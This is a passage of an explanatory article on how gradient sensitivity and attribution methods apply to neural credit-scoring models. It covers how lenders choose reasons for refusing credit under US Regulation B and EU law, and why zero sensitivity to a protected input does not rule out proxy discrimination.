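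Relevance patching, introduced in 2025, uses the coefficients of relevance propagation instead of gradients. Zhang and Wang report that it helps researchers identify circuits, groups of parts that together produce a behaviour. But accurate estimates for single parts don't guarantee an accurate circuit, since the effect of replacing two parts together can differ from the sum of the effects of replacing each alone.

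A lender rarely needs any of these approximations. Rescoring an applicant with one changed input takes a single forward pass.

### Local sensitivity against wider relevance

The mathematics paper *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (Robinson, Harichurn and colleagues, 2026) compares gradient rankings with permutation importance and SHAP on inputs that, like those of a scoring model, have fixed meanings. The researchers trained networks to classify three-dimensional spaces from long series of whole numbers. To interpret each network, they trained a second one to reproduce its logits from ten standardised features, such as the average gap between nonzero terms, and then ranked the features.

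In one of six tasks, all three methods ranked the average gap first. In other cases, the gradient ranking placed the largest coefficient in the series much higher than permutation importance and SHAP did. That feature did not appear so important when it was removed or when it was the only predictor. It has by far the longest tail of the ten features, which makes it similar to the payment amounts in the Taiwan data.

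Heavy tails aren't the whole explanation. In five of the six tasks, all three methods tended to favour features with shorter tails, although this tendency was usually weakest in the gradient ranking. The evidence is also indirect, because the rankings describe the second network. When the classifiers received the full series, the second network explained on average only 19% to 73% of the variance in their logits on held-out cases, depending on the task.

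The table compares how gradient methods work in the three kinds of model.

| | Scoring models | Image models | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of inputs | Same for every borrower | Pixel's meaning varies between images | Token position's meaning varies, but internal parts stay the same |
| Available ground truth | Rescored applications, plotted curves and repayment records | Little, except in purpose-built tasks | Exact effect of replacing an activation |
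| Main failure | Units, long tails and related inputs distort the ranking | Noisy slopes, and maps that show the picture more than the model | Curvature makes estimates wrong for large changes |
| Usual remedy | Common scales, caps and averages of several networks | Noisy copies, with random-weight and retraining tests | Second-order corrections and some exact measurements |

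## Reasons for refusal and checks for discrimination

Researchers use gradients on image and language models mainly to learn how those models work, but lenders also have legal duties to give refused applicants reasons and to avoid discrimination. A sensitivity measure can help validators check a scoring model, but it is a poor way to choose the reasons for a refusal, and it can't establish that a model treats men and women, or young and old, equally.

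### What a validator can check

Root mean square slopes show a validator which inputs the model responds to, and signed slopes show whether it responds in the right direction. In a fully connected network, the validator can count the applicants whose slope has the wrong sign. For example, if more late payments appear to lower the risk for 2% of applicants, the next step is to rescore those applicants with one more late payment and look at what they have in common.

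Other users need different explanations. Chen and colleagues write that regulators and managers use an overall account of the model, while loan officers prefer comparisons with earlier cases. A loan officer might learn that an applicant is two months late and resembles two earlier borrowers who had good traditional scores but failed to repay. A slope can't provide this comparison, because it depends only on the model and the applicant's own values.

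Chen and Ye plot their curves to check "conceptual soundness", a term from US bank supervision for whether a model's design makes sense. They cite a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On April 17, 2026, the OCC rescinded that handbook and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The same day, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their general guidance from 2011.

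The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* mentions "interpretability measures" once, as an option that may be more practical for some models than evaluating their theory. Benchmarking against other models is another option, and the guidance requires neither. It covers neural scoring models but not generative AI, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

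The guidance also recommends comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes. Sensitivities can't replace this comparison because they don't use repayment records. In the Give Me Some Credit model, the ranking showed that the network made little use of card utilisation, but other studies of the same data were needed to show that this was probably a fault.

Banks that buy a model may not receive its code, so they may be unable to compute slopes by backpropagation. If the vendor lets them score altered applications, they can change one input at a time and record how much the score changes. For late-payment counts, this difference is a better measure than the slope.

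### Three candidate reasons for one refusal

Consider a lender whose model has

log-odds = −5 + min(d, 2) + 0.5q + 0.3v

where d is the number of late payments, q is the number of recent applications for credit and v is the share of the card limit in use, in steps of 10 percentage points. The lender approves anyone with a probability of default of 17% or less. An applicant with four late payments, one recent application and half the limit in use has log-odds of −1 and a probability of 26.9%, so the lender refuses.

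The table shows three ways to find the reason. The baseline is a person with zero for all three inputs.

| Input | Slope per step | Attribution against the baseline | Smallest change in this input alone that leads to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0 | 2.0 | Three fewer |
| Recent applications | 0.5 | 0.5 | None is enough |
| Share of limit in use | 0.3 | 1.5 | About 20 percentage points less (two steps) |

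Recent applications have the largest gradient, late payments have the largest attribution, and the share of the credit limit in use requires the smallest change.

An applicant who followed the gradient would still be refused, because the probability of default without the recent application would be 18.2%, which is above the cut-off. The gradient's ranking of features also depends on the unit used for each one. If v ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, its slope would be 3, and the share of the limit would rank first instead.

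Late payments explain half of the difference from a clean record, but the applicant can't undo them. Using 30% of the credit limit instead of 50% would bring the probability down to 16.8%, and the applicant may be able to do that within months. This is the smallest of the three changes but the most useful as advice, although it leaves out the late payments, which raised the score the most.

The smallest change isn't unique either. If two inputs may change, the applicant could have one fewer recent application and use 47% of the limit. To choose between these options, the lender must weigh one fewer application against 17 percentage points of a card limit, and the slopes don't show which change is easier for a borrower.

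### Reasons under US law

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires lenders to give refused applicants reasons, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. Under the regulation's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The lender must either state specific reasons or explain that the applicant has 60 days to ask for them. The statement of reasons must give the principal ones, and failing to reach a qualifying score doesn't count as a reason.

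The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, does not require a particular method for selecting reasons from a scoring system. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

For an additive model, both methods are baseline attributions. The lender takes the height of each curve at the applicant's value and subtracts the average height in the comparison group. Suppose the groups have the averages below. The figures are in log-odds of default, so a positive difference counts against the applicant.

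| Input | Applicant | Average, just passed | Difference | Average, all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Recent applications | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Share of limit in use | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The first method ranks the share of the limit first because most people who only just passed also had late payments. The second ranks late payments first. Both methods are acceptable under the commentary, which treats up to four reasons as helpful, so a lender could avoid choosing between the two inputs by listing both. Recent applications, which has the largest gradient, comes last by either method. A lender who used the largest gradient to pick the reason here would report a minor factor and omit the main ones.

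Under the commentary, the reasons may include only factors that the system actually scored. Observational SHAP can break this rule, because it can attribute part of a score to an input that the model ignores. The notice must also include every principal reason, even one the applicant would find puzzling, such as the age of a car. If the lender refuses automatically because of a past bankruptcy, the notice must give the bankruptcy as a reason, whatever the scoring model's slopes or attributions.

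Assigning one importance to a whole group of related inputs makes a ranking more stable, but a lender can combine inputs only so far because a refusal notice has to be specific. For example, the CFPB's instructions for its sample notices say that a lender who considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". By the same reasoning, "payment history" could be too vague if the model counted only delays of 90 days or more.

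A lawful notice may not help the applicant much. The commentary does not require the lender to state the direction of an effect or explain what change would lead to approval. For example, the lender may write "length of residence" without explaining that the period was too short. A signed slope or the smallest change needed for approval would be a useful addition to the required reasons, provided the lender labels it as advice about a new application.

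A 2022 CFPB circular confirmed that lenders must explain refusals even when they use complex algorithms. A second circular, CFPB (2023), concluded that lenders who use AI may not rely on the checklist of reasons in the sample forms when those reasons don't accurately describe why they refused the applicant.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The withdrawal has limited practical effect because the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the act and the regulation. The instructions for the sample forms still include the second circular's main point, that a lender can't just tick the closest reason on the list.

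### Reasons under EU law

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores are high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for lenders to interpret their output, and must examine the training data for possible bias. Article 86 gives a person affected by a significant decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The Act doesn't prescribe gradients, Shapley values or any other measure of feature importance.

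The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest. A lender who plans around the later date needs to confirm that the amendment is in force.

Applicants also have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions made solely by automated means. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders (case C-634/21). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling matters for explanations because the agency has the model and can compute attributions, while the lender may see only the score.

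Chen and colleagues described the GDPR as including a right to an explanation. Lawyers disputed for years whether it does, and the EU's Court of Justice settled much of the dispute in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. An agency that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

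The court also suggested, without requiring this method, that it might be enough to explain to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. In the worked example, the lender could explain that using 30% of the limit would have led to approval, but making no recent applications would not have. Such an explanation is closer to the smallest change that would alter the decision than to an attribution. The gradient would be adequate only if it remained accurate all the way to the cut-off.

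### Why zero sensitivity doesn't mean equal treatment

If a model doesn't use sex or age as an input, its sensitivity to them is zero by construction, but other inputs can still act as proxies for them. In the Lending Club data described earlier, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, so a model without age could recover much of the information about age from credit history.

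Credit history length can gain importance in a model by standing in for group membership, as in this example. Groups A and B have the same number of applicants. In the training data, 10% of group A and 20% of group B defaulted. Within each group, people with short and long credit histories defaulted at the same rate, but short histories are more common in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
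| Share with a short history | 20% | 60% |
| Default rate, short history | 10% | 20% |
| Default rate, long history | 10% | 20% |
| Average estimate from a model that uses only history | 14.2% | 15.8% |
| Refused at a cut-off of 15% | 20% | 60% |

A model that uses both group and history would estimate 10% for everyone in group A and 20% for everyone in group B. Changing the group would change the estimate by 10 percentage points, and changing the history would have no effect.

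If we retrain the model without group as an input, it estimates a default risk of 17.5% for people with short histories and 13.3% for people with long ones. The estimates differ because three-quarters of the people with short histories are in group B, compared with a third of those with long histories. The model's sensitivity to group is now zero, but a short history adds 4.2 percentage points to the estimate, even though history length is unrelated to default within either group.

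For a linear regression with one remaining input x, the change follows from a standard formula:

new slope of x = old slope of x + slope of g × cov(x, g)/var(x)

Here g is the removed input, cov is the covariance and var is the variance. In the example this gives 0 + 10 × 0.10/0.24 = 4.2 points. With many remaining inputs, each may carry a small part of the removed input's effect, so a model can reproduce a difference between groups without any one input being an obvious stand-in.

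Removing the group changed who was refused. At a cut-off of 15%, the first model would have refused everyone in group B and nobody in group A. The second refuses 60% of group B and 20% of group A. But it refuses people in group A whose default rate is only 10%, because their short histories make them resemble people in group B.

A validator who wants to know where a gap comes from can measure each input's contribution to it. In an additive model, the gap between the groups' average log-odds is

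Σ_j [average of f_j(x_j) in group B − average of f_j(x_j) in group A]

An input with a steep curve adds nothing to this sum if its values have the same distribution in both groups. An input with a slope of only 0.5 adds 1.0 if the groups' averages are two units apart. A sensitivity ranking ignores the difference between the groups, so it can place the first input above the second even though only the second adds to the sum.

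The size of the gap doesn't show whether the model is fair. In the example, the second model refuses group B three times as often as group A, which looks unfair to group B. But it overestimates the risk in group A (14.2% against an actual 10%) and underestimates it in group B (15.8% against 20%), so by that standard it favours group B. A lender can't use slopes to choose between these standards, and both comparisons require data on group membership.

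Explanations can be manipulated to make a model look less discriminatory than it is, so validators should test the model's decisions as well as its explanations.

### Removing protected inputs in practice

Removing protected inputs had little effect on the accuracy of Chen and Ye's fully connected network. On the Taiwan data, its AUC was 78.6% with sex, education, marital status and age as inputs, and 78.9% without them. On Give Me Some Credit, it was 81.1% with age and 80.0% without it.

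Chen and Ye conclude from the Taiwan result that the four inputs are not important. The result supports a narrower conclusion, that the network can rank borrowers about as well without them. The inputs may have little to do with default, or the other 19 inputs may carry the same information. In the second case, the network could still refuse men and women at different rates. The AUC can't distinguish between these explanations, and Chen and Ye don't report approval or error rates by group.

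The gain of 0.3 points isn't evidence that removing the inputs helped. The test set has 7,500 borrowers, 1,623 of whom defaulted, so each AUC has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The difference between two networks tested on the same borrowers is less uncertain, but retraining a network from different starting weights can also change its AUC slightly.

The loss of 1.1 points on Give Me Some Credit is more likely to be real. The test set is four times as large, and age had some predictive value that the remaining inputs couldn't replace. Those inputs may still have replaced part of it. The number of dependents, which probably varies with age and marital status, stayed in the model and ranked fourth by sensitivity. To check whether it stands in for age, an analyst could compare its curve in models trained with and without age, or try to predict age from the remaining inputs.

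Chen and Ye write that lenders usually leave age out to avoid discrimination, but in the US, ECOA permits its use in certain credit-scoring systems. Chen and Ye's monotonicity constraints concern a different kind of fairness, and a model can satisfy them while refusing one group far more often than another.

### Proxies under US discrimination law

ECOA prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or have exercised certain consumer rights. In 2026, the law changed on neutral inputs that affect groups differently.

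From 1977, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", also called disparate impact. Under this test, a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group and had no legitimate justification. The commentary stated that neutral factors in credit-scoring systems could be challenged under the test. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removes the test. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

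The CFPB argues that the text of ECOA doesn't refer to effects, unlike other statutes under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims. The earlier rule relied instead on congressional reports, including a Senate report that left courts free to look at a practice's effects. The National Consumer Law Center objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the change contradicts 50 years of consistent positions from Congress, courts and regulators. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA covers disparate impact.

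According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a lender can still be liable for intentionally discriminating by using a neutral criterion as a proxy for a protected characteristic. Lenders may also continue to look for proxies and monitor outcomes by group. A sensitivity ranking can help support a claim of intentional proxy discrimination by showing that a model relies heavily on a suspicious input, but it can't show why the lender included that input.

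Mortgage lenders have another reason to test for group differences. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and the new rule does not change liability under that act or under state laws, according to the legal blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026).

Opponents have challenged the rule in two federal courts. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in the District of Columbia on May 27, 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second case, which the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed in Massachusetts on October 29. If either challenge succeeds, lenders may again have to justify neutral inputs that disadvantage a protected group.
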